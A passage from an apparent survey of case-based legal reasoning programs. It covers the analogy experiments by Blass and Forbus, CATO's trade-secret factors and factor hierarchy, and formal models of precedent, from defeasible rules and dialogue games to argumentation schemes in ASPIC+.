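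The study used 100 Illinois cases of assault, battery and trespass. A language-processing program turned a simplified English description of each case's facts into logical statements about who did what to whom. The Structure Mapping Engine, a program based on Gentner's theory, then aligned pairs of cases. An alignment yields candidate inferences, which are facts of one case that should have a counterpart in the other if the analogy holds. If the candidate inferences from a stored case included the correct outcome of the next case, the system merged the two cases into a general pattern.

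A pattern records how often each fact occurs in the cases that went into it, and the system ignored facts below a threshold of 60 per cent. If one trespasser crossed a lawn, another a barn and a third an orchard, those details should drop out and the entry onto someone else's land should remain. Blass and Forbus used the patterns in three ways:

- Direct analogy compared the new case with patterns and single cases of both outcomes, and copied the outcome of the best match.
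- Pattern analogy used only patterns from cases in which the court found liability. If the match suggested liability and nothing more, the defendant was liable. If it suggested other facts too, the system took these for missing elements of the claim and found no liability.
- Rule learning turned the same patterns into if-then rules and applied all of them.

They compared these with the language models legalBERT, which chose among four possible answers, and GPT-J, which wrote its own. The table gives the number of correct first answers on the strictest test.

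| Method | All 100 cases | 71 with liability | 29 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 47 | 23 | 24 |
| legalBERT | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| Pattern analogy | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| Direct analogy | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-J | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The learned rules did best, but their score overstates how well they worked. The test counted a case without liability as correct whenever no rule produced a finding of liability, so a program with no rules would have scored 29. In the cases with liability, the learned rules found the right conclusion only about a third of the time. Blass and Forbus accept that the scoring method may have inflated the results on cases without liability. The problem is extreme for pattern analogy, which recognised 2 of the 71 cases with liability.

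The patterns included incidental facts. For example, Blass and Forbus note that a pattern learned from many dinners may include their taking place in the evening, so that a festive dinner in the afternoon seems to lack something essential. They had hoped that the facts uniting legal cases would be abstract enough to avoid this problem. Letting pattern analogy ignore two unmatched facts raised its number of correct first answers only from 28 to 32.

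With up to six attempts at each case, direct analogy rose from 17 to 46 and GPT-J from 12 to 52. This suggests that finding the right case to compare is a large part of the difficulty, but the method can't be used on an undecided case, because the program needs the correct answer to determine when to stop. The learned patterns also came from all the other cases in the collection, including later ones that a real court could not have cited. Both language models were weak even for 2023, and Blass and Forbus suggested repeating the test with ChatGPT.

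### What each representation costs

An expert has to define the dimensions first, deciding which features of a field of law matter and which side each one favours. Each case then takes little space to store, but someone still has to read and analyse it. Rissland and another student, Jody Daniels, later reduced this work with a program called SPIRE, which covered home offices and personal bankruptcy. SPIRE used a few analysed cases to search a large collection of decisions for similar ones, then picked out the passages about a particular feature, such as whether a bankrupt debtor was sincere. Cases from the top two layers of HYPO's lattice worked well as starting points for the search.

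GREBE's networks take more work per case. The person encoding a decision must record its people, events and relations. They must also record which facts the court relied on for each legal term, and lawyers may disagree about that. The vocabulary has to be consistent too. If one network has the plaintiff "revealing" a design and another has it "disclosing" one, the program cannot match them unless the two relations are marked as similar.

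Blass and Forbus avoided the legal analysis but still needed the simplified descriptions, the language-processing program and a large general knowledge base. A lawyer can inspect their system's reasoning, because the alignment shows which people and acts it matched with each other. Most of the field instead moved towards descriptions that take less work to produce, and in 2023 Blass and Forbus described factors as one of its main ways of representing cases.

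## CATO: factors, and how a difference is played up or down

CATO (Case Argument Tutorial), which Vincent Aleven built with Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s, was designed to teach law students to argue from precedents. It reduced each case to a list of factors. According to Bench-Capon, students had to learn which differences between two cases they could use as distinctions, which of those the other side could downplay, and how to downplay them.

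### From scales to 26 factors

HYPO worked from the facts of a case. In CATO, a human analyst reads the decision and marks which factors are present, so the program never handles the facts. The catalogue has thirteen factors for each side.

| Favour the plaintiff | Favour the defendant |
|---|---|
| F2: defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change sides | F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations |
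| F4: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | F3: the employee who left was the sole developer |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | F5: the agreement was not specific |
| F7: a former employee brought the plaintiff's tools | F10: plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders |
| F8: defendant gained a competitive advantage | F11: the knowledge was about a line of business, not technical |
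| F12: outsiders had to keep the information confidential | F16: reverse engineering would reveal the information |
| F13: a noncompetition agreement existed | F17: defendant developed the information independently |
| F14: defendant used restricted materials | F19: plaintiff took no security measures |
| F15: plaintiff's product was unique | F20: competitors knew the information |
| F18: the products were identical | F23: plaintiff waived confidentiality |
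| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | F24: the information was obtainable elsewhere |
| F22: defendant used invasive techniques | F25: defendant did reverse-engineer the information |
| F26: defendant used deception | F27: plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum |

Fourteen of these correspond to points or ranges on HYPO's dimensions. F10 covers the whole scale for the number of outsiders told, except the plaintiff's end, and F27 is a point near the defendant's end. F6 covers the whole scale of security measures except the bottom, which became F19. The other twelve factors were new, and most are about honest and dishonest ways of getting information. CATO had 148 cases to HYPO's 33, so new types of fact were likely to turn up.

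The simplification made sense for teaching. A student with two lists of factors can see at once where the cases differ, and the lesson did not cover turning facts into factors. Most of HYPO's dimensions were already yes-or-no facts, so CATO lost few real scales.

In *Crown v. Kawneer*, HYPO could reply that Crown had told far fewer outsiders than the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross*. CATO can't make this reply because its factors record only that F10 (disclosure to outsiders) is present in both cases. Similarly, F6 (security measures) can apply both to a plaintiff who does little more than lock a drawer and to one who makes every employee sign an agreement.

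Rissland and Ashley discussed the change in a short 2002 note on dimensions and factors. Bench-Capon, drawing on that note, says some of the confusion was about terminology. Both research groups had come to prefer "factor" because it sounded more legal and less mathematical. Rissland's group in Massachusetts used it as a new name for HYPO's dimensions, while Ashley's group in Pittsburgh used it for the yes-or-no features. The meaning of "factor" in a 1990s paper therefore depends on which group wrote it.

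BankXX, a program on personal bankruptcy from Rissland's group, kept the scales. One of its ways of storing a case was to list the case's position on every dimension that applied. Most later work adopted the Pittsburgh factors instead, and Bench-Capon thinks BankXX was unduly neglected. He accepts that using factors did no harm to the task CATO taught. The loss of the scales matters most in disputes like *Crown*, where the number of disclosures was at issue.

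### Which differences count as distinctions

*Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) explains the lesson with a dispute over a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade. A tavern owner invented the drink, took steps to protect the recipe (F6) and was the only one selling it (F15). In negotiations he disclosed the recipe (F1) to a sales agent of the Jack Daniel's distillery, who knew it was secret (F21). The distillery then sold an identical cocktail (F18) without paying him. Anyone could have worked out the recipe from the drink (F16). Without F15 and F18, these are exactly the factors of the invented case N.

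The tavern owner cites *Boeing v. Sierracin*, a 1987 decision that Boeing won. The two cases share F1, F6 and F21. Seven more factors are present in only one of them, but the distillery can use only four of the seven to distinguish *Boeing*:

| Factor | Present only in | Favours | Usable by the distillery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16: reverse engineering would reveal the information | Lemonade | Defendant | Yes |
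| F4: signed nondisclosure agreement | *Boeing* | Plaintiff | Yes |
| F12: outsiders had to keep the information confidential | *Boeing* | Plaintiff | Yes |
| F14: restricted materials used | *Boeing* | Plaintiff | Yes |
| F15: unique product | Lemonade | Plaintiff | No |
| F18: identical products | Lemonade | Plaintiff | No |
| F10: disclosure to outsiders | *Boeing* | Defendant | No |

To distinguish a precedent that the plaintiff won, the defendant needs a factor that makes the new plaintiff's case weaker than the earlier plaintiff's. This can be either a factor that favours the defendant and is present only in the new case, or one that favours the plaintiff and is present only in the precedent. The last three factors in the table make the tavern owner's case stronger than Boeing's, so raising them helps the tavern owner.

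Law students often notice a difference without asking which side it favours, and end up making the opponent's argument. Desai and Ashley built a version of the program, CATO-Dial, that teaches this lesson through a courtroom scene with characters from the Perry Mason television series. The student plays Mason, who represents the defendant. If he tries to distinguish *Boeing* on F15, F16 and F18 together, the opposing lawyer replies that two of these factors make a decision for the plaintiff even more justified than it was in *Boeing*. The judge agrees, and Mason's assistant whispers a hint.

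In case N, the test gives the same distinctions as HYPO: F4 and F16 against case A, and F10 and F21 against case B.

### The factor hierarchy

A list of distinctions does not show how much each one matters. To help judge this, CATO has a factor hierarchy, a graph that links the 26 factors (the base factors) to more general conclusions called abstract factors, such as that the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. Like a base factor, an abstract factor is present or absent and always favours the same side. The links lead up to five issues that the law requires a court to settle before reaching the outcome: whether the information was valuable, whether the plaintiff tried to keep it secret, whether the parties had a confidential relationship, whether the defendant used the information, and whether the defendant obtained it by improper means.

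The links do not classify things, as a link from "spaniel" to "dog" would. They record reasons. Signing a nondisclosure agreement is a reason to conclude that the defendant had notice, and a waiver of confidentiality is a reason to conclude the opposite. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2015), in *Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, list all the links in the hierarchy that Aleven published in his 1997 dissertation. These are the ones that matter most for N:

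| Abstract factor or issue | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of confidentiality (F115) | F4, F13, F14, F21 | F5, F23 |
| Express confidentiality agreement (F121) | F4 | F23 |
| Efforts to keep the secret when dealing with the defendant (F122) | F4 | F1 |
| Efforts to keep the secret from outsiders (F123) | F12 | F10 |
| Information available elsewhere (F108) | F16, F24 | None |
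| Information known or available (F105) | F108, or that the information is known (F106) | None |
| *Issue:* confidential relationship (F114) | F115, F121 | None |
| *Issue:* efforts to maintain secrecy (F102) | F6, F122, F123 | F19, F23, F27 |
| *Issue:* information valuable (F104) | F8, F15 | F105 |

Factors in the same case can support opposite conclusions, so Aleven marked links as strong or weak. In his example, a plaintiff's unique product (F15) suggests that nobody outside the business knows the information behind it. But if the plaintiff has also disclosed that information in a public forum (F27), outsiders do know it, and the program should not suggest otherwise. Marking the links lets the program's builder enter this judgement directly, without a precedent to support it.

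Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Suppose a defendant deceived the plaintiff (F26) but also took the product apart to learn how it worked (F25). The first factor supports the conclusion that the defendant used questionable means, and the second counts against it. Bench-Capon thinks there may be no general answer, and that one might have to go back to the facts of the particular case, which CATO does not have.

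### Emphasising and downplaying

Students using CATO had eight argument moves. Most came from HYPO and its three-step argument, but the hierarchy made two new ones possible: emphasising a distinction and downplaying one.

To emphasise a distinction, the arguer follows the links upwards from the unshared factor to an abstract factor that is present in one case and absent in the other, then states the difference in those terms. For example, "the earlier defendant signed a form" becomes "the earlier defendant had agreed to keep the secret, and this one had not".

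An arguer downplays a distinction by finding another factor linked to the same abstract factor. If the case that lacks the distinguishing factor has a different one that supports the same conclusion, the arguer can say that the cases are alike in what matters. A second factor in the case that has the distinguishing one can also cancel the distinction. In *Boeing* the outsiders had promised to keep the information confidential (F12), and in the Lemonade case nobody had. The tavern owner can answer that Boeing needed those promises because it had told outsiders (F10), whereas he had told none. He can then argue that both plaintiffs kept their secret as far as outsiders are concerned.

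A factor usually has several links above it, so the program also has to choose how general the description should be. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) describes methods that make this choice to suit the two cases and block a description that other factors strongly contradict.

The missing agreement in N shows why the level matters. In A the buyer signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4), which supports three abstract factors: notice of confidentiality, an express confidentiality agreement, and efforts to keep the secret when dealing with the defendant. In N the manufacturer signed nothing but knew that the mechanism was confidential (F21), which supports only notice of confidentiality.

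The manufacturer will therefore emphasise the distinction at the other two. The buyer in A was bound by an express agreement, and the manufacturer was not. The adhesives company also protected itself in its dealings with the buyer, whereas the lock maker explained its mechanism in negotiations (F1) without getting a promise in return. Only F4 could fill either gap.

The lock maker will downplay the distinction by comparing the cases at the more general level of notice of confidentiality. Both defendants knew that they were receiving a secret, since one had signed an agreement and the other's internal messages show that it understood this. Notice is also enough to support a confidential relationship, the issue above it in the hierarchy, even without an express agreement.

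F21 can therefore replace F4 for one purpose out of three. The hierarchy contains both arguments, and a court would have to choose between them by deciding why the law protects secrets shared in negotiations. The missing signature matters a lot if the duty of confidence comes from a promise, but little if it comes from knowingly taking advantage of someone's trust. The lock maker can't make up for the missing signature with its security measures (F6), because the adhesives company had both.

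The other three distinctions are harder to answer. For each one, the table shows the result of searching under the abstract factor directly above it for a factor that could replace or cancel it.

| Precedent | Distinction | Can the other side downplay it? |
|---|---|---|
| A, cited by the lock maker | Only the defendant in A signed an agreement (F4) | Yes, through F21, at notice of confidentiality |
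| A, cited by the lock maker | Reverse engineering would reveal the secret only in N (F16) | No |
| B, cited by the manufacturer | Only the plaintiff in B told outsiders (F10) | No |
| B, cited by the manufacturer | Only the defendant in N knew the information was confidential (F21) | No |

HYPO ranked B as more on point than A. With the hierarchy, B looks like weaker support for the manufacturer, who has no good answer to either of the lock maker's distinctions. The lock maker can answer one of the manufacturer's two distinctions from A, but still has to answer the other, the ease of reverse engineering. CATO, like HYPO, sets out these arguments without naming a winner.

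### A legal theory inside the program

CATO's builders had to decide that knowing a secret is confidential serves one of the three purposes that signing an agreement serves, but not the other two. Lawyers could dispute both judgments. HYPO's builders also had to choose dimensions and decide which side each one favoured, but CATO's builders wrote in why each fact matters as well, so a student who learns from the program learns their view of trade secret law.

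Aleven justified the strong and weak links by arguing that in some conflicts "it is self evident how they should be resolved", so looking for a precedent would be pointless. That is convincing for information disclosed in a public forum, but it covers only the obvious conflicts. For the rest, a better defence is that the program generates alternative interpretations of the same difference. The hierarchy did not determine whether the missing agreement in N was important, and each side found an argument in the hierarchy.

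This defence fails if a link is missing, because one side then can't find an argument. Reverse engineering is an example. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues turned Aleven's hierarchy into a program that decides cases, by giving each abstract factor and issue a rule that weighs the reasons for and against it. They ran it on 32 real cases. It got all ten of the defendants' wins right but only 15 of the 22 plaintiffs' wins. In five of the seven errors, reverse engineering would have revealed the secret (F16), and these were the only cases with F16 that a plaintiff had won. When F16 was present, the program could not find that the information was a trade secret. One of the five was the tavern owner's claim against Jack Daniel's.

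CATO itself would not have failed in this way, because it builds arguments from all the factors together and no single one decides the case. But the missing link still matters to an advocate. In *Goldberg v. Medtronic* (1982), another of the seven errors, the information was available by lawful means. A federal appeal court held that this did not release Medtronic from its duty of confidence, because Medtronic had not obtained the information that way. The lock maker needs this argument, since the manufacturer never took a lock apart. A lawyer who knew *Goldberg* would make it, but nothing in the hierarchy links a duty of confidence to the question of whether the information was available elsewhere.

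The error was at least easy to find because the links are written down. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues traced the wrong answers to one branch and proposed refining it. A disagreement over factors is harder to trace, because the program contains only the analyst's conclusions. For example, Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues' list of factors for the tavern owner's case leaves out identical products (F18), which Desai and Ashley include in their teaching version.

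### CATO in the classroom

Aleven and Ashley (1995) acknowledged another limit of the model, that it contained little of the background knowledge lawyers bring to an argument. In *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* they tested whether it could still be useful for teaching. Of seventeen beginning law students, some worked with CATO under the guidance of a human tutor, and the others had more traditional classroom teaching without the model.

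Teaching with CATO was as good as classroom teaching but no better. Students could use the model flexibly and add background knowledge where needed, at least with the tutor's help. The program's own arguments got higher grades than the students' arguments, which Aleven and Ashley took as a sign that students could learn more from the model than they had so far. That is possible, but a program that writes good arguments is not necessarily a good teacher. Because a human tutor led the sessions, the study also couldn't show what students would learn from the program alone.

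In a later controlled experiment in a first-year legal writing course, Aleven compared students who used CATO with small groups led by an instructor (*An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*). According to AcaWiki's summary of the 1997 paper on the evaluation, *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, CATO's students were less well prepared to write a legal memo. A memo has to combine many arguments into an analysis of the whole dispute, which takes more than finding and answering distinctions.

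Desai and Ashley then compared two ways of teaching with the same model. In the summer of 2000 they randomly assigned 45 incoming law students to CATO or to the courtroom version, CATO-Dial. Both groups had eight two-hour sessions, and only the last two, on distinguishing, differed between them. CATO explained why a student's chosen distinctions would or wouldn't work, while CATO-Dial had an opponent exploit the mistakes. The table gives the average scores, out of ten, on the test afterwards.

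| Question | CATO-Dial | CATO |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make and answer arguments | 7.07 | 6.71 |
| 2. Make and answer arguments | 6.20 | 6.29 |
| 3. Define relevant similarities and differences | 7.40 | 8.00 |
| 4. Criticise someone else's argument | 4.60 | 2.14 |
| 5. Argue about a problem recalled from memory | 6.47 | 5.14 |
| 6. Argue about an unfamiliar area, fair use in copyright | 6.40 | 2.00 |

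The courtroom scene made no clear difference on the skills that both groups had practised. The large gap on fair use was the only statistically significant result. Desai and Ashley call the gap on question 5 nearly significant, with a p-value of 0.052, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

The result on fair use is encouraging, because law changes and students need skills that carry over to new subjects. But it comes from only 22 of the 45 students. The rest dropped out or did too little of the work in the last two sessions. In the CATO-Dial group 15 of 22 students remained, compared with only 7 of 23 in the other group. The remaining students in the two groups had similar scores on a test before the course, but they may still have differed in motivation. Neither group had ordinary teaching, so the experiment could not show whether CATO-Dial teaches distinguishing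 better than a law professor.

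## Precedents as defeasible rules, and argument schemes

HYPO and CATO set out both sides' arguments about case N, the dispute over the lock, but do not work out which arguments survive the replies. Prakken therefore calls both programs rhetorical in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. In the 1990s, several researchers turned to logic to define when an argument from precedent succeeds.

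They also wanted one system for precedents and statutes. CABARET had needed a controller to pass questions between its rules and its cases, and *Legal decision making as dialectical theory construction* calls the gap between models of the two kinds of reasoning "unwarranted". The obstacle was that a statute's conclusion normally follows once the facts meet its conditions, whereas a court has to weigh one side's factors against the other's. A defeasible rule can express this weighing, because its conclusion stands only until a stronger reason defeats it.

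### Two rules and a priority

Prakken and Sartor (1998), in *Modelling Reasoning with Precedents in a Formal Dialogue Game*, turned each precedent into two defeasible rules and a priority between them. The factors that favoured the plaintiff become the conditions of a rule for the plaintiff, and those that favoured the defendant become the conditions of a rule for the defendant. The priority records which rule prevailed. This is the translation of the two invented precedents:

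| Precedent | Rule for the plaintiff | Rule for the defendant | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adhesive) | r1: if F4 (signed agreement) and F6 (security measures), the plaintiff wins | r2: if F1 (disclosure in negotiations), the defendant wins | r1 over r2 |
| B (pump) | r3: if F6, the plaintiff wins | r4: if F1, F10 (disclosure to outsiders) and F16 (reverse engineering), the defendant wins | r4 over r3 |

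In N, the lock maker disclosed its secret in negotiations, which meets the conditions of r2, and took security measures, which meets the conditions of r3. These rules conflict, and neither court ranked one above the other, since r2 comes from A and r3 from B. The precedents therefore do not decide N.

The factors need no weights, because every priority comes from a decision. A later plaintiff who has a signed agreement and security measures, and whose only weakness is a disclosure in negotiations, wins by r1. Extra factors in that plaintiff's favour do not change the result, so the rules reproduce a fortiori argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) point out in *Reasoning with Legal Cases* that the translation strictly justifies only a fortiori arguments, while new cases usually bring new combinations of factors. Other researchers looked for further priorities in the values that the law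 protects.

Two rules are also too few to represent a decision that a court reached in steps. Prakken's lectures *Formalizing Practical Argumentation* (1998) give an example about whether someone had changed domicile. One argument against a change relied on a company being domestic. The company had property in the country, but its headquarters and president were elsewhere, and the court decided that it was not domestic. The decision about the company gets its own pair of rules and its own priority, and it removes a condition that the argument against a change needed. A later party can then use the finding about the company without relying on the rest of the decision, much as GREBE could reuse a court's finding on a single legal term.

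### Dropping a condition

The lock maker cannot use r1 as it stands, because the manufacturer signed nothing. It can drop the condition that requires an agreement and argue from a shorter rule, that a plaintiff who took security measures wins. Prakken and Sartor called this move, their version of analogy, broadening. To beat r2, the shorter rule must also keep r1's priority, which amounts to claiming that the court in A would have ruled the same way without the agreement.

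The manufacturer replies by distinguishing A. The logic represents this reply as another rule: if there was no signed agreement, the shortened rule does not apply. This rule blocks the lock maker's inference but doesn't determine who should win the case.

Prakken and Sartor placed these moves in a dialogue game between a proponent, who makes a claim, and an opponent, who tries to defeat it. The game starts from the facts of the new case and a stock of common-sense rules, and either player may bring in shortened rules and distinctions from the case base. The proponent moves first and may not repeat an argument, and every later move must answer an earlier one. A player is winning at a given stage if the other cannot reply using only the premises already in play, though the other can still reopen the dispute by bringing in something new from the precedents. The proponent must answer every line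 of attack, because the game is meant to test a claim, not to imitate a realistic dispute.

Suppose the lock maker is the proponent in N. It argues from r1 without the agreement, and the manufacturer distinguishes A. The lock maker falls back on r3, whose conditions N fully meets. The manufacturer answers with r2, and the lock maker's claim fails because it has no priority with which to defeat r2.

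The manufacturer does no better as proponent. It can drop the condition of disclosure to outsiders from r4, but the lock maker replies that it told no outsiders. If the manufacturer then relies on r2, the lock maker answers with r3. Unlike in HYPO, the lack of a winner here is a finding about N, and another precedent could change it.

The translation gives a doubtful answer if the manufacturer did sign an agreement. N then meets every condition of r1, which has priority over r2. The manufacturer can only argue from a shortened r4, which the lock maker can distinguish as before, so the lock maker wins. A real court could still distinguish A, because reverse engineering was possible only in N.

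The lectures define a distinction only as a reply to a dropped condition, so a new fact that favours the loser has no effect until some rule mentions it. Adding "if F16, the defendant wins" to the common-sense rules would restore the stand-off, but a model of distinguishing should not depend on someone adding such a rule.

### Arguments that defeat arguments

Later work separated building arguments from deciding which of them to accept, two tasks that the dialogue game had combined. To decide which arguments to accept, it used abstract argumentation, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Dung ignored what arguments contain and recorded only which argument defeats which. A set of arguments is admissible if no member defeats another member and every outside argument that defeats a member is itself defeated by some member. A preferred extension is an admissible set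 that no larger admissible set contains. It represents one position that a person could defend as a whole.

In N, the arguments from r2 and r3 defeat each other, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each side. The lock maker's argument from the shortened r1 belongs to neither, because the manufacturer's distinction defeats it and nothing defeats the distinction. If the lock maker found an argument that defeated the distinction, the argument from the shortened r1 would become acceptable again.

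Dung's theory does not explain where the arguments come from or why one defeats another. ASPIC+, a framework that Prakken helped to develop, adds this. It builds each argument as a tree, from premises through inference rules to a conclusion. Some premises are axioms, which nobody may challenge, and others are ordinary premises, which an opponent may deny. Inference rules are either strict, like the rules of logic, or defeasible. An opponent can therefore attack an argument in three places:

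- Undermining attacks an ordinary premise. The manufacturer might deny that the lock maker restricted access to its drawings.
- Rebutting attacks the conclusion of a defeasible step. The manufacturer might argue from r2 that it should win.
- Undercutting attacks the defeasible step itself. The manufacturer might argue that the shortened r1 does not apply without an agreement.

An undermining or rebutting attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than the part it attacks. An undercutting attack always succeeds, because it states an exception to the rule.

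### Schemes for citing a precedent

An argument scheme is a reusable pattern of argument together with the standard ways of attacking it. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson wrote CATO's moves as such schemes in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases* (2011). Prakken, Wyner and colleagues then turned the schemes into defeasible rules in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (2013).

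Both versions first sort the factors in the new case and the precedent by which side they favour and whether both cases have them. N and A share F6 for the plaintiff and F1 for the defendant. Only N has F21 (the defendant knew the information was confidential) and F16, and only A has F4.

A plaintiff cites a precedent in two steps:

1. **Preference.** The cases share certain plaintiff factors and certain defendant factors, and the plaintiff won the precedent. Therefore the shared plaintiff factors outweigh the shared defendant factors.
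2. **Outcome.** The shared plaintiff factors outweigh the shared defendant factors. Therefore the plaintiff should win the new case.

The first step already drops a condition by leaving out any plaintiff factor that the new case lacks. An opponent can undercut this step by pointing to such a factor, which may have tipped the balance in the precedent, or rebut it with a counterexample, a case with the same shared factors in which the defendant won. An opponent can undercut the second step with a distinction that the 1998 rules missed, by pointing to a defendant factor found only in the new case, which the earlier court never had to weigh.

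The plaintiff can answer either type of distinction by downplaying it, which in ASPIC+ means undercutting the undercutter. As in CATO, the plaintiff looks in the factor hierarchy for a factor that can replace or cancel the one causing trouble. Applied to N, with A as the precedent, the schemes produce five arguments:

| Argument | Content | Attacks | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plaintiff in A won, so F6 outweighs F1 | None | Yes |
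| 2 | F6 outweighs F1 (from argument 1), so the lock maker should win | None | No |
| 3 | The signed agreement (F4) is present only in A | 1 | No |
| 4 | The manufacturer's knowledge (F21) replaces the agreement, since both show notice of confidentiality | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | Reverse engineering (F16) is possible only in N | 2 | Yes |

Argument 4 defeats argument 3, so argument 1 stands, and the lock maker may rely on A for the preference that security measures outweigh disclosure in negotiations. But no argument defeats argument 5, so this preference does not decide N. CATO could list the same distinctions and replies, but the schemes also show that the lock maker's case fails at the step from the preference to the outcome. If the lock were a unique product (F15), that factor could cancel the reverse engineering, and argument 2 would stand.

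The manufacturer can use B as a counterexample to argument 1, or as its own main precedent in the same two steps. Either way, the lock maker can distinguish B as it could in CATO. The manufacturer has no reply, and neither side's precedent settles the case.

Prakken and colleagues tested the schemes on the tavern owner's claim against Jack Daniel's, with *Bryce v. Gladstone* as the precedent. Bryce, a software company, had presented its method for designing information systems to potential customers, who then produced a manual that duplicated it. Bryce won. The tavern owner's unique product cancels the ease of reverse engineering, and his security measures replace the agreement that Gladstone had signed. But Bryce could show identical products (F18), a factor not listed for the tavern owner's case. His argument therefore fails, although the actual jury found for him and awarded him one dollar.

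This failure depends entirely on an analyst's choice to leave F18 off the list. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the identical cocktail may have been too obvious to mention. If F18 were included, as it is in Desai and Ashley's version, every distinction could be answered and *Bryce* would be a good precedent.

Their use of security measures in place of the agreement is also questionable, because Bryce had both and the scheme does not check whether the replacement factor was already present in the precedent. The 2011 version let one factor replace another only if both had the same parent in the hierarchy, while the 2013 definition accepts any common ancestor, however distant. Prakken and colleagues concede that the parties might have to argue about the relative strength of the two factors.

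### What the proofs cover, and where the factors come from

Because the schemes are rules in a defined logic, Prakken and colleagues could prove that the system meets the standard rationality postulates for ASPIC+. Its accepted conclusions therefore never contradict one another, and anything that follows from them by strict rules is also accepted. As part of the proof, they showed that the axioms are consistent by constructing a small model with one factor, one precedent and one new case.

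These guarantees matter to anyone who relies on a program's output, since a system that accepted both "the plaintiff wins" and "the plaintiff does not win" would be useless. But they would still hold if the analyst had misread every decision. In the basic schemes, each case's factors cannot be disputed and the hierarchy from CATO is fixed.

Prakken and colleagues tried to make the first of these assumptions open to argument. Their example is *Pierson v. Post*, in which Post was hunting a fox and had cornered it when Pierson killed it. Post sued and eventually lost, because pursuit alone did not give him possession. If an analyst records the factor "not caught", Post has no argument left, because his lawyer's whole argument was that a hunter so close to certain capture should count as having caught the animal.

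They therefore added rules that link facts to factors, each with a justification. One rule, based on the authority of the Roman emperor Justinian, is that an animal is not caught without bodily possession. Two opposing rules about hot pursuit have no authority behind them and represent what the parties argued. An opponent can attack a rule through its source, as Post's side did by arguing that Justinian was too ancient to follow.

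They also brought back some of HYPO's scales. Each factor gets a position from +10 (best for the plaintiff) to −10 (best for the defendant). In their example, information that competitors already know (F20) is at −6, and information that they could have obtained elsewhere (F24) is at −4. A plaintiff therefore has trouble using a precedent with F24 to excuse F20 in the new case, because F20 favors the defendant more strongly.

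A threshold stops small differences from counting. With a threshold of 20 disclosures, the difference between 3 and 4 is insignificant, but the difference between 3 and 40 is significant. Prakken and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may come from a feel for legal practice, or even from personal preference. A high enough threshold, they note, would keep *Bryce* usable as a precedent for the tavern owner, so the person who sets the threshold can decide the case.

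*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) later gave schemes for each stage after a court has established the facts: deciding which factors are present, resolving the issues and determining the outcome.

### Analogy or rule application

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a judge who follows a precedent applies a rule taken from it or draws an analogy to it. As Katharina Stevens defined the difference in 2018, a judge who applies a rule works it out from the precedent alone and then applies it to the new case, while a judge who draws an analogy considers both cases together and looks for similarities and differences. In 2019, Atkinson and Bench-Capon asked whether the computer models apply rules or draw analogies.

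They classify HYPO and CATO as analogical because both programs start from the new case and compare precedents with it. The 2007 forerunner of the argument schemes is also analogical. They regard Prakken and Sartor's translation as the turning point towards rules, because anyone can write down the rules and priorities before a new case arises. Most later models, including John Horty's definition of when a precedent binds, are also rule-based.

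That classification fits the priorities better than broadening. The lock maker drops the signed agreement from r1, rather than the security measures, because N lacks the agreement. It chooses the shortened rule by looking at both cases, which is analogy by Stevens's definition. Prakken's lectures describe analogy and distinguishing as heuristics for introducing premises. On this view, comparing the cases suggests a rule, which is then tested in the logic.

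The argument for treating precedents as rules is that rules explain how a precedent constrains a later court, and a program can check them. Stevens lists critical questions for both rules and analogies. For a rule, a critic asks whether it is the best reading of the precedent, whether the new case meets its conditions, whether the judge has applied it validly, and whether an additional feature of the case defeats it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon found that answering all but the first question is mostly a matter of checking. For an analogy, a critic asks whether the cases are alike in a legally relevant way and whether the surrounding law allows the comparison. These questions are much harder to program.

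Stevens prefers analogy, although she thinks both approaches can work once amended. Comparing the cases directs the judge towards plausible readings of the precedent that cover the new case. It also lets anything count as a relevant difference, while a rule-based model recognises only the differences on a list that somebody has drawn up. Exceptions can be added later, but only once someone has thought of them.

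Atkinson and Bench-Capon's main point is that this list obscures where analogy is mostly used, which is in deciding whether a factor is present. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968) the Supreme Court of California allowed a mother who saw her child killed in a road accident to claim for emotional distress, and one consideration was how closely she was related to the victim. Stevens imagines that the witness is a kindergarten teacher, whose lawyer argues that teachers, like mothers, love the children they care for. The court might reject this because teachers look after many children for a short time. A nurse who had brought the child up, like Juliet's in Shakespeare's play, would have a better claim. Once the court has accepted or rejected the comparison with a mother, it knows whether the factor "close relationship" is present and can decide the rest by applying a rule.

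The judges in *California v. Carney* drew similar comparisons. They could treat the motor home as a car or as a dwelling, and its living area as something like luggage or like a closed compartment in a car. The majority treated the motor home as a vehicle because it stood in a city car park and seemed to be in use as one. The answer might have been different if it had stood in a trailer park. The dissent compared it with a house. No earlier decision of the Court had dealt with a motor home, so no list of factors from past cases could have included the factor that mattered here.

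In the lock dispute, an analyst recorded F21 because the manufacturer's internal messages show that it knew the mechanism was confidential. If the manufacturer had written only that the mechanism was not public yet, the parties would have argued about whether that amounted to knowledge, probably by comparing the messages with those in other cases. Neither the rules nor the schemes for citing precedents would help them until someone had decided whether F21 applied.

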